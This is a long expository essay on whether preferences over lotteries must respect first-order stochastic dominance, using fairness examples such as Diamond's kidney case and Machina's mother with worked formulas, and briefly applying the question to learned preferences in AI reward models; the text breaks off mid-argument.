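# Must preferences over lotteries respect first-order stochastic dominance? Fairness, axioms and learned preferences

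## Lotteries, preferences and stochastic dominance

First-order stochastic dominance requires an agent to rank gamble P at least as high as gamble Q if P gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of success. The philosopher Russell observes in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* that decision theorists widely accept this condition, and it seems a very modest requirement for a rational agent.

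An ordinary case casts doubt on whether preferences must respect stochastic dominance. An official has a single indivisible prize and two equally deserving candidates, Ann and Bob. She thinks it would be exactly as good for Ann to get the prize as for Bob to get it. May she rationally prefer tossing a coin to giving the prize to either of them outright? The toss is attractive because it gives both of them a chance. But either Ann or Bob will end up with the prize, and the official could have brought about either result without the coin. If "Ann gets the prize" and "Bob gets the prize" describe everything that matters about the results, her preference for the toss violates stochastic dominance.

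### Lotteries and preferences

A lottery is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1, so all of the official's options are lotteries, including the two that involve no coin. The probabilities may be objective chances or an agent's degrees of belief. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, treated them as objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism fits either interpretation.

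If P and Q are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αP + (1 − α)Q is a lottery that gives each outcome x the probability αP(x) + (1 − α)Q(x). Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains a mixture as the counterpart of a two-stage lottery, in which a chance device first selects P or Q and the selected lottery then runs. Suppose the official tosses a coin, gives Ann the prize on heads, and on tails tosses again between Ann and Bob. Ann's overall chance is ¾. Drawing one of four cards, three of them Ann's, would give the same mixture, because a mixture includes only the overall probabilities and not the number of tosses. Treating the two procedures as the same lottery is a substantive assumption, because someone who cares about procedures might care how a chance of ¾ came about.

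A preference relation ranks lotteries in pairs. P ≽ Q means that the agent considers P at least as good as Q. The agent strictly prefers P to Q if P ≽ Q but not Q ≽ P, and is indifferent between them if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ P. The official strictly prefers a lottery over some options to each of those options, which economists call a preference for mixing.

### From statewise dominance to stochastic dominance

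Dominance is simplest when the agent knows which result each option yields in each state of the world. One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state that has positive probability. Russell illustrates this with a card drawn from a shuffled deck. Gamble A gives the agent a scooter if the card is red, and gamble B gives the agent a scooter if it is a diamond. A statewise dominates B because it gives the scooter whenever B does and also when the card is a heart.

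If B instead pays on a club, A no longer statewise dominates it, because a club brings the scooter under B and nothing under A. But B's chance of a scooter is still ¼, and A's is ½. If only the probabilities of the outcomes matter in comparing gambles, the change of suit makes no difference and A is still at least as good as B. First-order stochastic dominance expresses this reasoning by comparing the probabilities directly.

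The definition starts from a ranking of sure outcomes. Lottery P dominates lottery Q if, for every outcome x,

P(at least as good as x) ≥ Q(at least as good as x).

The dominance is strict if the inequality is strict for some x. To illustrate the test, suppose lottery P pays $0, $50 or $100 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Lottery Q pays the same amounts with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Lottery R pays $0 with probability 40% and $100 with probability 60%.

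| Chance of winning | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least $0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| at least $50 | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| at least $100 | 50% | 30% | 60% |

P strictly dominates Q because its figure is higher in two rows and lower in none. Machina describes this relation as a shift of probability towards higher payouts. Moving 10 percentage points from $0 to $50 and 20 points from $50 to $100 turns Q into P. R does not dominate Q. Its average payout is higher ($60 against $50), but it gives a lower chance of winning at least $50. Dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked like this, so someone who badly needs $50 can choose Q over R without violating it.

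The outcomes in the example don't have to be amounts of money. If we replace the three amounts with "no recovery", "partial recovery" and "full recovery", the table compares three medical treatments. To apply the test, a patient only has to rank these outcomes, not say how much better a full recovery is than a partial one.

### What follows when two outcomes tie

The official regards the two results as equally good, so each counts as "at least as good as" the other. The probability of a result at least as good as Ann's getting the prize is therefore 1 if Ann receives it outright, 1 if Bob does, and ½ + ½ = 1 if the official tosses a coin. The same probabilities hold for a result at least as good as Bob's getting it. The probability of anything better is 0 under all these options. So every lottery over the two results weakly dominates every other, and an agent who respects dominance must be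 indifferent among them all, including a draw in which Ann has nine tickets and Bob has one. Russell treats equally good results as a single outcome, and on that reading the official has only one lottery available.

The official might reply that she accepts strict dominance and rejects only the weak form, which produces the verdict about ties. But suppose that a small cheque comes with the prize if she gives it to Ann outright, which makes this result slightly better than either result of the toss. Giving Ann the prize and the cheque then strictly dominates tossing the coin. If the official values the toss more than the cheque, she will still toss, and she will violate strict dominance too.

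A more promising reply is that the two results are not tied. They may be what philosophers call incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. In that case, Ann's outright win has probability 1 of a result at least as good as Ann's winning and probability 0 of one at least as good as Bob's winning, while the toss has probability ½ of each. Neither option dominates, so the official may toss her coin. The cheque can be used to test roughly whether she holds this view. If a small bonus would decide her between the two results, she was treating them as equal.

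Incomparable outcomes also call for a better definition of dominance, as Russell shows with an example about coffee shops. Inga wants good coffee and a calm room, and she finds these two goods incomparable. One shop provides both with probability ⅔ but is otherwise closed, in which case she loses most of a day's writing. The other provides both, coffee alone or calm alone, with probability ⅓ each. The usual test compares, for each outcome, the probability of getting something at least as good. By this test the unreliable shop dominates, because it does better for "both" (⅔ against ⅓) and equally well for every other outcome. Yet only the unreliable shop carries any risk of the worst outcome. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, Russell proposes testing sets of outcomes as well as single ones, where a set that contains an outcome must also contain every better one. The set "coffee, calm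 or both" has probability ⅔ at the unreliable shop and 1 at the other, so the unreliable shop no longer dominates. The two tests agree when the agent can rank all the outcomes, as the official can.

### The expected-utility theorem

The standard theory of rational choice under risk puts much stronger conditions on preferences than dominance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that four axioms together determine the form that an agent's preferences must take:

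- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one of them as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: the ranking of P and Q does not change when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery R. In symbols, P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R, for every α above 0 and up to 1.

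An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u, which attaches a utility number to each outcome, such that

P ≽ Q exactly when Σ P(x)u(x) ≥ Σ Q(x)u(x).

Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utility numbers weighted by their probabilities. In an entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Abram Demski describes rational decision-making on this account as best-average-case decision-making. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes are not, because they represent the agent's attitude to risk.

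The money lotteries make this concrete. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for $0, $50 and $100, Q has an expected utility of 5 and R has 6. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, for someone to whom the first $50 matters most, Q has 6.6 and R still has 6, so the ranking flips. The ranking of P over Q cannot flip. The difference between their expected utilities is

0.1 × [u($50) − u($0)] + 0.2 × [u($100) − u($50)],

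which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. The weights 0.1 and 0.2 are simply the gaps between P and Q in the table. Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of lecture notes, proves the general result for continuous amounts of wealth: every expected-utility maximizer who likes more wealth prefers one lottery to another if and only if the preferred lottery dominates. The "only if" part works by construction. Where the condition fails over some range of wealth, one can write down a utility function that rises steeply there and hardly at all elsewhere, and the agent with that function chooses the other lottery.

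Expected utility therefore cannot represent the official's preference. If u(Ann wins) equals u(Bob wins), every weighted average of the two is that same number, so the coin toss cannot have a higher expected utility than either outcome. Her preference violates the independence axiom. Mixing "Ann wins" half and half with "Bob wins" gives the coin toss, while mixing "Bob wins" with itself just gives "Bob wins". Since she is indifferent between Ann winning and Bob winning, independence implies that she should also be indifferent between the toss and Bob's outright win.

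Some of the axioms are more widely accepted than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, though most decision theorists still ask that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. Machina gives the usual defence of independence, in which a coin yields R on tails and a choice between P and Q on heads. If the coin lands tails, the choice made no difference, and if it lands heads, the agent faces the original choice again, so it seems only reasonable to choose as before.

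People often violate independence. In the best-known example, Maurice Allais offered two pairs of gambles over $0, $1 million and $5 million, and the most common pattern of choices is inconsistent with it. Machina reports experiments in which subjects read arguments for and against expected utility and showed no general shift towards it. But neither of Allais's pairs contains a gamble that dominates the other. Independence and transitivity together imply dominance, though an agent can give up independence and still respect dominance. The official's coin toss is more radical than Allais's choices because it violates both independence and dominance.

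*Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity* (Grant, 1995) studies agents who are probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that they rank uncertain options only by the probabilities of the outcomes. Their preferences obey neither independence nor a weaker, related monotonicity condition. The paper's subtitle refers to "Machina's Mom", a mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which of her children gets a single treat than give it to either child outright.

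### Fairness before and after the lottery

The official wants to be fair. Under risk, fairness can be ex ante, which concerns the chances people have before a lottery is resolved, or ex post, which concerns what they have afterwards. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, distinguish the two with an example from Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In the version below, a fair coin determines what Ann and Bob receive under each of three policies.

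| Policy | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Gap in expected amounts | Average gap after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win or both lose | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for one prize | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prize to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin for the prize is as equal ex ante as letting both win or both lose, and as unequal ex post as giving the prize to Ann. Someone who looks only at final holdings therefore has no reason to toss the coin, and the official's reason for tossing it is purely ex ante. Gajdos and Maurin think a sensible evaluation should consider both kinds of equality, so they would rank the policies in the order shown in the table.

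Concern for chances alone can lead to odder rankings than the official's. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a change in climate that will either help people at high latitudes and hurt people at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without the change, but nobody's expected well-being falls, because everyone may turn out to be a winner. An evaluator who applies a preference for equality only to expected well-being must call the change harmless while regarding each possible result as a disaster. This ranking violates statewise dominance, even without the further assumption that only probabilities matter. Ann and Bob's case is milder, because the final results tie in each state.

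Fleurbaey accepts the tie only if the numbers for Ann and Bob include everything relevant. He argues that if a win after a fair draw is better than the same win by decree, something relevant is missing from the numbers. Much therefore depends on the outcome description, the choice of which facts count as part of an outcome.

### Learned preferences

The same questions arise for rankings that come from machine learning. Developers of AI systems often show people two answers at a time, ask which is better, and fit a function that gives higher scores to the answers people tend to choose. The ranking by score is a learned preference. So is the ranking implied by a trained model's choices in an experiment, even if no one intended to teach it that ranking.

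Calling such a ranking a preference leaves open whether it reflects a judgement or only a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices. For a fitted function or a trained model, researchers can check the scores and the choices against dominance. A function fitted only to single answers ranks sure outcomes but not a coin toss between two of them. If its designers rank lotteries by average score, the ranking automatically respects dominance relative to the function's own ranking of answers. A model that chooses directly between lotteries is not guaranteed to respect dominance.

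## Why a parent might prefer a coin toss

The official's preference for a coin toss entered economics as an objection to utilitarianism. In the 1950s John Harsanyi argued that if individuals and society satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and society respects its members' unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond (1967) replied with a two-page comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, based on a small example.

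### Diamond's example

A society of two people has one good to allocate, and whoever gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. Under one option a fair coin decides who gets the good, and under the other person 1 gets it however the coin lands. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call these options Fair and Unfair. Their example is one donated kidney and two patients whose need, potential benefit and waiting time are equal.

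| Option | Heads (person 1, person 2) | Tails (person 1, person 2) | Expected sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unfair | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The utilities add up to 1 in every cell, so a utilitarian who weights the two people equally is indifferent between the options. Diamond thought society should choose Fair, because Unfair denies person 2 a "fair shake", and he concluded that expected utility theory should not govern society's choices. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the example or close relatives of it to Robert Strotz, who had presented it some years earlier as a paradox about just income distributions. Diamond used it against Harsanyi, who answered that the social observer should meet ordinary standards of rationality.

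Amartya Sen, whose discussion made Diamond's example famous, noticed that it needs a stronger assumption than utilitarianism does. To add up utilities, one only has to compare the sizes of people's gains. Diamond's two outcomes are mirror images only if levels of well-being are comparable too, and the two people are equally well off with the good and equally well off without it. If going without the good left person 2 comfortable and person 1 miserable, their gains from it could still be equal, but the case for giving person 2 a chance would be much weaker.

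The example is a problem for more than expected utility theory. Fair and Unfair have the same result on heads, and different but equally good results on tails. Anyone who thinks that options with equally good results in every state are equally good overall must therefore be indifferent between them. Bradley and Stefánsson derive this indifference from the weak form of statewise dominance, which they call State Dominance, without using probabilities or an independence axiom.

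### Machina's parent

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes the mother mentioned in Grant's subtitle. She has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it outright to Abigail or to Benjamin, but she prefers a coin toss to either, and Machina thinks her preference is rationally defensible.

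Mongin and Pivato regard this as Diamond's example again, and formally it is. But the change of setting closes off one way of containing the damage. Diamond's complaint was about society's ranking, and someone could accept it while holding that each individual should maximize expected utility. The mother is an individual, and the ranking that violates the theory is her own. (In Machina's paper the story continues with the losing child asking for a second toss.)

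Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, write the mother's preference as V(Z) > V(X) = V(Y), where X and Y are the two options and Z is the toss between them. They also consider V(Z) > V(X) > V(Y), where she prefers X to Y but still prefers the toss to both. They find her position even more awkward in this case, since the coin may commit her to Y, which she would never have chosen outright.

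### A worked example

A simple formula produces both patterns. Let p be Abigail's chance of getting the treat, so that Benjamin's is 1 − p. Let a be the value that the parent attaches to Abigail's winning and b the value that she attaches to Benjamin's, and write d for the difference a − b. Label the children so that d is at least 0. The parent ranks lotteries by

V(p) = pa + (1 − p)b + kp(1 − p), with k > 0.

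The first two terms are an ordinary expected utility. Plotted against p, they form a straight line that is flat if a = b and otherwise highest at one end, so on their own they never make a toss better than both sure outcomes.

The last term is k times the product of the children's chances. It is zero if either child is certain to win, and it peaks at k/4 when the chances are equal. The number k measures how much the parent cares about giving both children a chance. A similar product appears in bargaining theory, where John Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, points out that for a single indivisible item this solution prescribes a coin toss. V is a simple case of a quadratic formula that Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal derived from axioms in 1992.

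To compare a lottery with giving Abigail the treat outright, subtract V(1), which is just a:

V(p) − V(1) = pa + (1 − p)b + kp(1 − p) − a

= −(1 − p)a + (1 − p)b + kp(1 − p)

= (1 − p)(kp − d).

The factor 1 − p is positive whenever Benjamin has any chance. The lottery therefore beats the sure outcome exactly when kp > d, or equivalently when Abigail's chance is above d/k. Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0 and k = 1, so the parent slightly prefers that Abigail win.

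| Abigail's chance p | Expected utility | Value of shared chances | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Setting the slope of V to zero gives d + k(1 − 2p) = 0, so the best probability of giving Abigail the treat is p = ½ + d/(2k), which is 0.6 here. The parent would ideally draw from ten tickets, six of them Abigail's. This draw beats giving Abigail the treat outright by 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.16. A fair coin does almost as well.

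### Weak and strict violations

If the parent has no favourite result, d is 0 and the best lottery is a fair coin, which beats either sure outcome by k/4. Like the official, she then violates the weak form of dominance. But she never chooses a strictly dominated option, because no option is strictly dominated when the results tie in her ranking.

With d = 0.2, giving Abigail the treat outright strictly dominates the draw with ten tickets. The probability of a result at least as good as Abigail's winning is 1 with the gift and 0.6 with the draw, while the probability of a result at least as good as Benjamin's winning is 1 in both cases. The parent still prefers the draw. Its 40% risk of the result she considers worse lowers her expected utility by 0.08, but she gains 0.24 from the shared chances.

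Violations of weak and strict dominance tend to go together, as they did with the official's cheque. When the gap d between the results is below k, the gain from the best lottery over the better sure outcome is (k − d)²/(4k). This gain shrinks smoothly from k/4 as d grows from zero, so a parent who violates weak dominance at a tie also violates strict dominance when the gap is small. To avoid this, she would have to reject the toss at the slightest difference between the results, however much she valued it at a tie.

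### Similar preferences that respect dominance

Some people who like to mix options don't violate dominance, because the options they mix are themselves lotteries. Neither of the earlier money lotteries, Q and R, dominates the other. An agent might rank lotteries by the score s(3 + 2t), where s is the chance of winning at least $50 and t is the chance of winning $100. Her ranking respects dominance, because the score rises whenever one of s and t rises and the other does not fall.

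| Lottery | s | t | s(3 + 2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.52 |
| A fair coin between Q and R | 0.65 | 0.45 | 2.535 |

She is indifferent between Q and R but strictly prefers to let a coin choose between them. That violates independence but not dominance. Compared with Q, the mixture gives a lower chance of at least $50 but a higher chance of $100, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of the mixture and R. Dekel and colleagues allow for agents like her. They assume throughout that players' preferences respect dominance, and among such preferences they distinguish those that favour mixing from those that oppose it.

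The parent has no such freedom, because she mixes sure outcomes. If she can rank two sure outcomes, then either one strictly dominates the other or each weakly dominates the other, and a mixture can never strictly dominate the better of them. Dominance leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked, however. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) gives an example of a person who prefers one lottery to another although dominance ranks neither above the other. When dominance leaves two lotteries unranked, a person can prefer a mixture of them to either one without violating dominance.

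In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious agent gives extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* shows that such an agent will often rank a coin toss between two equally good options below choosing one of them outright. This cannot happen if both options are sure outcomes, because in Buchak's theory a toss between equally good sure outcomes is exactly as good as either. The agent's view of tossing for gambles reflects her attitude to risk and has little bearing on the case of Abigail and Benjamin.

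A dislike of unequal results is another thing that people mistake for the parent's preference. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, discuss a standard formula for it by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If I receive m and you receive y, my utility is

U(m, y) = m − e × max(y − m, 0) − g × max(m − y, 0),

where e is the weight I put on being behind you and g the weight I put on being ahead. Take e = 0.5 and g = 0.25. A coin that gives both of us 1 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 0.5. A coin that gives one of us 1 and the other nothing has an expected utility of ½(0.75) + ½(−0.5) = 0.125. So I strictly prefer that we win or lose together, and I am maximizing expected utility all the same.

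But this dislike is no reason to toss a coin for a single treat. Getting the treat outright is worth 0.75 to me, and the toss is worth less. If the parent dislikes inequality between her children, she subtracts the same penalty from a and b, which leaves d unchanged and adds nothing to k. Bradley and Stefánsson generalize the point to theories that first value each social outcome without regard to its chance and then combine the values in some way. No such theory can favour the coin, because it treats two equally good outcomes as the same.

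The two concerns can lead to opposite choices. Mongin and Pivato cite an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one policy gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain, while another gives 4 to the winner of a coin toss and nothing to the loser. The toss gives each of them an expected amount of 2, but it always leaves a gap of 4 between them, compared with 2 under the sure policy. Someone who dislikes unequal results will choose the sure policy, while someone who wants equal prospects may choose the toss.

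To isolate the concern for chances, Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who finds it at least as good to keep 8 and give someone else 5 as to have 7 each. Now suppose a coin toss determines whether the division she chooses takes effect. If it doesn't, she gets 1,000 and the other person gets nothing. She may then prefer 7 each, to compensate the other person for the risk of getting nothing. This preference violates independence. It also violates dominance, because she rejects a division she ranks at least as high, and doing so improves nothing if the coin lands the other way. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading economic models of fairness, when extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities, cannot represent such a preference.

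Finally, the children have dominance rankings of their own. If each child cares only about getting the treat, a lottery with a higher p dominates one with a lower p for Abigail, and the reverse is true for Benjamin. Research on fair assignment generally uses dominance in this sense. *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) applies it to each recipient's share of a random allocation to define when an assignment is proportional or envy-free. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) applies it to families in Uruguayan housing cooperatives, where regulations require the finished apartments to be assigned randomly unless the families unanimously agree on another procedure. The paper uses lotteries because assignments of indivisible apartments generally cannot be fair ex post.

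The parent can violate dominance with respect to her own ranking of who wins and still respect both children's rankings. Suppose there is some chance that nobody gets the treat, and let x and y be the children's chances of getting it. The natural extension of her formula is ax + by + kxy, which never falls when either child's chance rises, provided a, b and k are at least zero. She therefore never opposes a change that both children welcome. When the treat is certain to go to one child or the other, every change in p pleases one and disappoints the other, so their rankings disagree about the toss.

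### Changing the case

Whether the parent really has a preference of this kind depends on what she would do if the details were different.

**Unequal claims.** Bradley and Stefánsson defend the lottery only if it is no better for one person to get the good than for the other. They add that this judgement depends on one's view of justice, since some people would compare the patients' benefits directly and others would first give extra weight to a patient who is worse off. If Abigail missed out last time, the parent may think her claim is stronger. With k = 1, Abigail should get a 60% chance if the gap d is 0.2, a 75% chance if it is 0.5, and the treat without a draw if it is 1 or more. This matches the common reaction that a hospital should not toss a coin between a dying patient and one who can safely wait.

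Intuition is less clear about small gaps. Some might think that if Abigail's claim is twice as strong as Benjamin's, her chance should be twice as high, and Aziz and colleagues extend their results to recipients with unequal entitlements. The parent's formula gives her a ⅔ chance only if d happens to be a third of k. Others will feel that once Abigail has the better claim, she should simply get the treat. Peitler's explanation of the toss fits this second reaction. An arbitrator who is indifferent between two awards still has to choose one. She can toss a coin to break the tie and be indifferent about whether to use it, which is consistent with expected utility. Such an arbitrator stops tossing as soon as one claim is even slightly stronger, while a parent who values the chances themselves gradually shifts the odds as the gap grows.

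When the results tie, V(p) − V(1) equals kp(1 − p). A coin that favours Abigail nine times out of ten is therefore better than an outright gift to her by 0.09k, and a fair coin is better by 0.25k. This seems about right if the point is to give Benjamin some chance. But a parent might think that a heavily biased coin is no better than favouritism, or even worse because it looks like a sham. The formula doesn't represent that parent's view of equal treatment.

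The coin might be loaded in a direction the parent doesn't know. She thinks each child is equally likely to win, but one has a 90% chance and the other has 10%. If p is her degree of belief, this coin is as good as a fair one. If p is the objective chance, it is worth only 0.09k more than an outright gift. The formula works either way, so she has to decide whether fairness depends on her beliefs or on the objective chances.

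The parent may also be biased. Peitler observes that a coin prevents an arbitrator from awarding the item to a favourite. This is a good reason to require officials to use lotteries, and it is consistent with expected utility, since a biased official who chooses directly may well give the item to the wrong person. The reason disappears if the parent is certain that she is impartial, so if she still wants the coin, it must be for another reason.

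Peitler thinks that much of a coin toss's appeal comes from its being public. The loser may mind less if both children visibly had the same chance, and the winner may enjoy the treat more. If so, a public toss is better for both children than an unexplained decision, and a parent who maximizes expected utility can prefer it. If she tosses the coin in secret and announces only who gets the treat, she cannot strictly prefer the toss both to giving Abigail the treat outright and to giving it to the other child. Peitler asks readers to imagine a secret toss, set aside tie-breaking and bias, and consider whether they would still give up the expected-utility axioms for it. He would not, because he thinks fairness means giving everyone equal consideration and does not require equal expected outcomes.

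Many people will like the coin less when it is tossed secretly in the kitchen, which is evidence for Peitler's diagnosis. It isn't conclusive, because Diamond's complaint was that person 2 had no chance, and Benjamin has a chance in the secret toss even if he never learns of it. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that this chance might matter to him because a 50% chance of a kidney could be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. A parent who tosses the coin even when nobody will know has the preference that V describes, but tossing it in front of the children doesn't by itself show whether she has it.

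If the treat is a cake, the parent can cut it in half. She may strictly prefer this to giving the whole cake to either child. That preference raises no question of dominance, because half a cake each is a sure outcome with its own value. The split is also fair both before and after the fact. A coin toss is a substitute for splitting when the treat can't be divided.

Repetition can also remove the conflict with dominance. Ramezanian (2024), in *The Division Problem of Chances*, studies workers who receive new tasks every hour and who each have an ideal lottery, such as doing the first task with probability 0.6. He notes that the 0.6 can also be read as a share of the task. He mentions several motives for wanting a mixture that are unrelated to fairness, including a taste for variety, relief from possible regret and reluctance to take responsibility for a choice. Someone who likes variety can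 satisfy dominance by treating the whole sequence of tasks as the outcome. Likewise, a parent with a treat to give every day can alternate between the children instead of tossing a coin. Her preference conflicts with dominance only if she has one indivisible treat, will not have another to even things out, and still wants to toss.

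## The arguments that preferences must respect dominance

Defenders of dominance have three arguments against the parent. One relies on the independence axiom, one compares results state by state, and one claims that people who decide for others must be at least as rational as people who decide for themselves. She has to deny a premise of each.

### Moving probability to better outcomes

Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence. Take the money lotteries P and Q again, where P dominates Q. One shift of probability turns Q into a lottery M, and a second turns M into P.

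| Lottery | $0 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| M | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| P | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Q and M differ only in where they put 10% of the probability. Let S be the lottery that pays $0, $50 and $100 with probabilities 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. Then

Q = 0.1($0) + 0.9S and M = 0.1($50) + 0.9S.

The agent prefers $50 to $0, so by independence she prefers M to Q. For the other shift, let T pay the same amounts with probabilities 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. Then

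M = 0.2($50) + 0.8T and P = 0.2($100) + 0.8T.

She prefers $100 to $50, so she prefers P to M, and by transitivity she prefers P to Q.

The method works for any finite number of outcomes that the agent can rank. Starting with Q's worst outcome, she moves probability from each outcome to the next better one. She moves the amount by which P's probability of yielding that better outcome, or one ranked above it, exceeds Q's. Dominance guarantees that this amount is never negative. Each move leaves the lower outcome with the probability that P gives it, so there is always enough probability to move. With n outcomes, she needs at most n − 1 moves. If some outcomes tie, she can also move probability between them in either direction, and independence implies that she is indifferent to such moves.

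Each move replaces one sure outcome with another inside a larger lottery, so the proof uses only a restricted form of independence. Bradley and Stefánsson call this restricted axiom Substitution when the two outcomes are equally good. Dominance also implies the restricted axiom, because replacing an outcome with a better one always produces a dominating lottery. The two requirements are therefore equivalent for an agent who has transitive preferences and can rank all the outcomes. The proof will persuade someone who rejects dominance only if she finds it harder to deny that a single such replacement improves a lottery than to deny dominance in general.

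The official needs to make only one replacement. Having Ann win on tails instead of Bob turns her toss into an outright gift to Ann. She can object that the value of Bob's winning on tails depends on what would have happened on heads, because if Ann wins on heads, tails is Bob's only chance.

Defenders of independence reply that heads and tails never happen together, so what happens on one can't improve what happens on the other. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, illustrate this with a bottle of red wine and a steak. A diner who likes them equally may still care whether dinner is mostly wine or mostly steak, because she consumes both, whereas a lottery gives her only one. The official can accept this and still point out that Ann and Bob hold their *chances* at the same time. Before the toss each has a chance, and after the replacement only Ann does.

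Lederman (2023) defends independence in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, but leaves room for the parent's answer. He gives much the same two-stage argument as Machina, but only for agents who don't care about coin flips as such. He also asks what could explain a preference for one gamble over another if the agent prefers none of its prizes to any prize of the other. That is a good question for most agents, though Lederman allows an exception for people who like coin flips or like to avoid decisions. The parent instead prefers the toss because it gives both children a chance.

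### Dominance without full independence

An agent can reject the full independence axiom and keep the restricted form. Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, shows how. List the outcomes from worst to best as z₁, …, zₘ. Let r be an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The value of P is

u(z₁) + Σ [u(zⱼ) − u(zⱼ₋₁)] × r(P(at least as good as zⱼ)),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to m. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, since a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it.

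With utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for the three amounts and r(p) = p², P is worth 5 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.5² = 4.45 and Q is worth 5 × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3² = 2.9. P had to come out ahead because no term in the sum can be smaller for a dominating lottery. Such a lottery has at least as high a chance of reaching each outcome or a better one, r is increasing, and no improvement in utility is negative.

The same agent can make the choices that Allais found, for example if its utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5.

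| Gamble | $0 | $1 million | $5 million | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.04 − 0.04 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.04 | 0.9851 |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.0150 |

She chooses A over B and D over C. No expected-utility maximizer can make both choices, because replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A and B into C and D. In the remaining 11%, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble on $5 million. The restricted axiom compares only sure outcomes, so it does not apply to this choice.

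In the original prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a gamble's score is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its own probability. People give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose the weights for 10% and 20% are 0.19 and 0.26, and that the value of money equals its amount. A 20% chance of $100 scores 26. A 10% chance of $100 with a further 10% chance of $99 scores 19 + 18.81 = 37.81, although the first gamble strictly dominates it. Splitting one prize into two nearly equal ones raises the score, so the theory violates dominance as well as independence.

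Kahneman and Tversky supposed that people first edit their options and throw out any they see are dominated. This repair makes preferences intransitive. A sure $30 scores 30, so the agent prefers the split gamble to the sure $30 and the sure $30 to the 20% chance of $100. But in a direct choice between the two gambles, she sees that the 20% chance of $100 dominates and takes it. The later version of prospect theory, from 1992, adopted Quiggin's idea and doesn't need this editing step.

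Rank-dependent utility cannot account for the parent's preference. If Abigail's and Benjamin's wins have the same utility, the difference between them is zero, and it stays zero whatever weight the theory gives it.

### Lining up the results state by state

The argument from states can be illustrated with a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and it doesn't use mixtures. The draw determines the payouts of two options, one with P's probabilities and the other with Q's. Each option's payouts are assigned to the tickets in numerical order, from worst to best.

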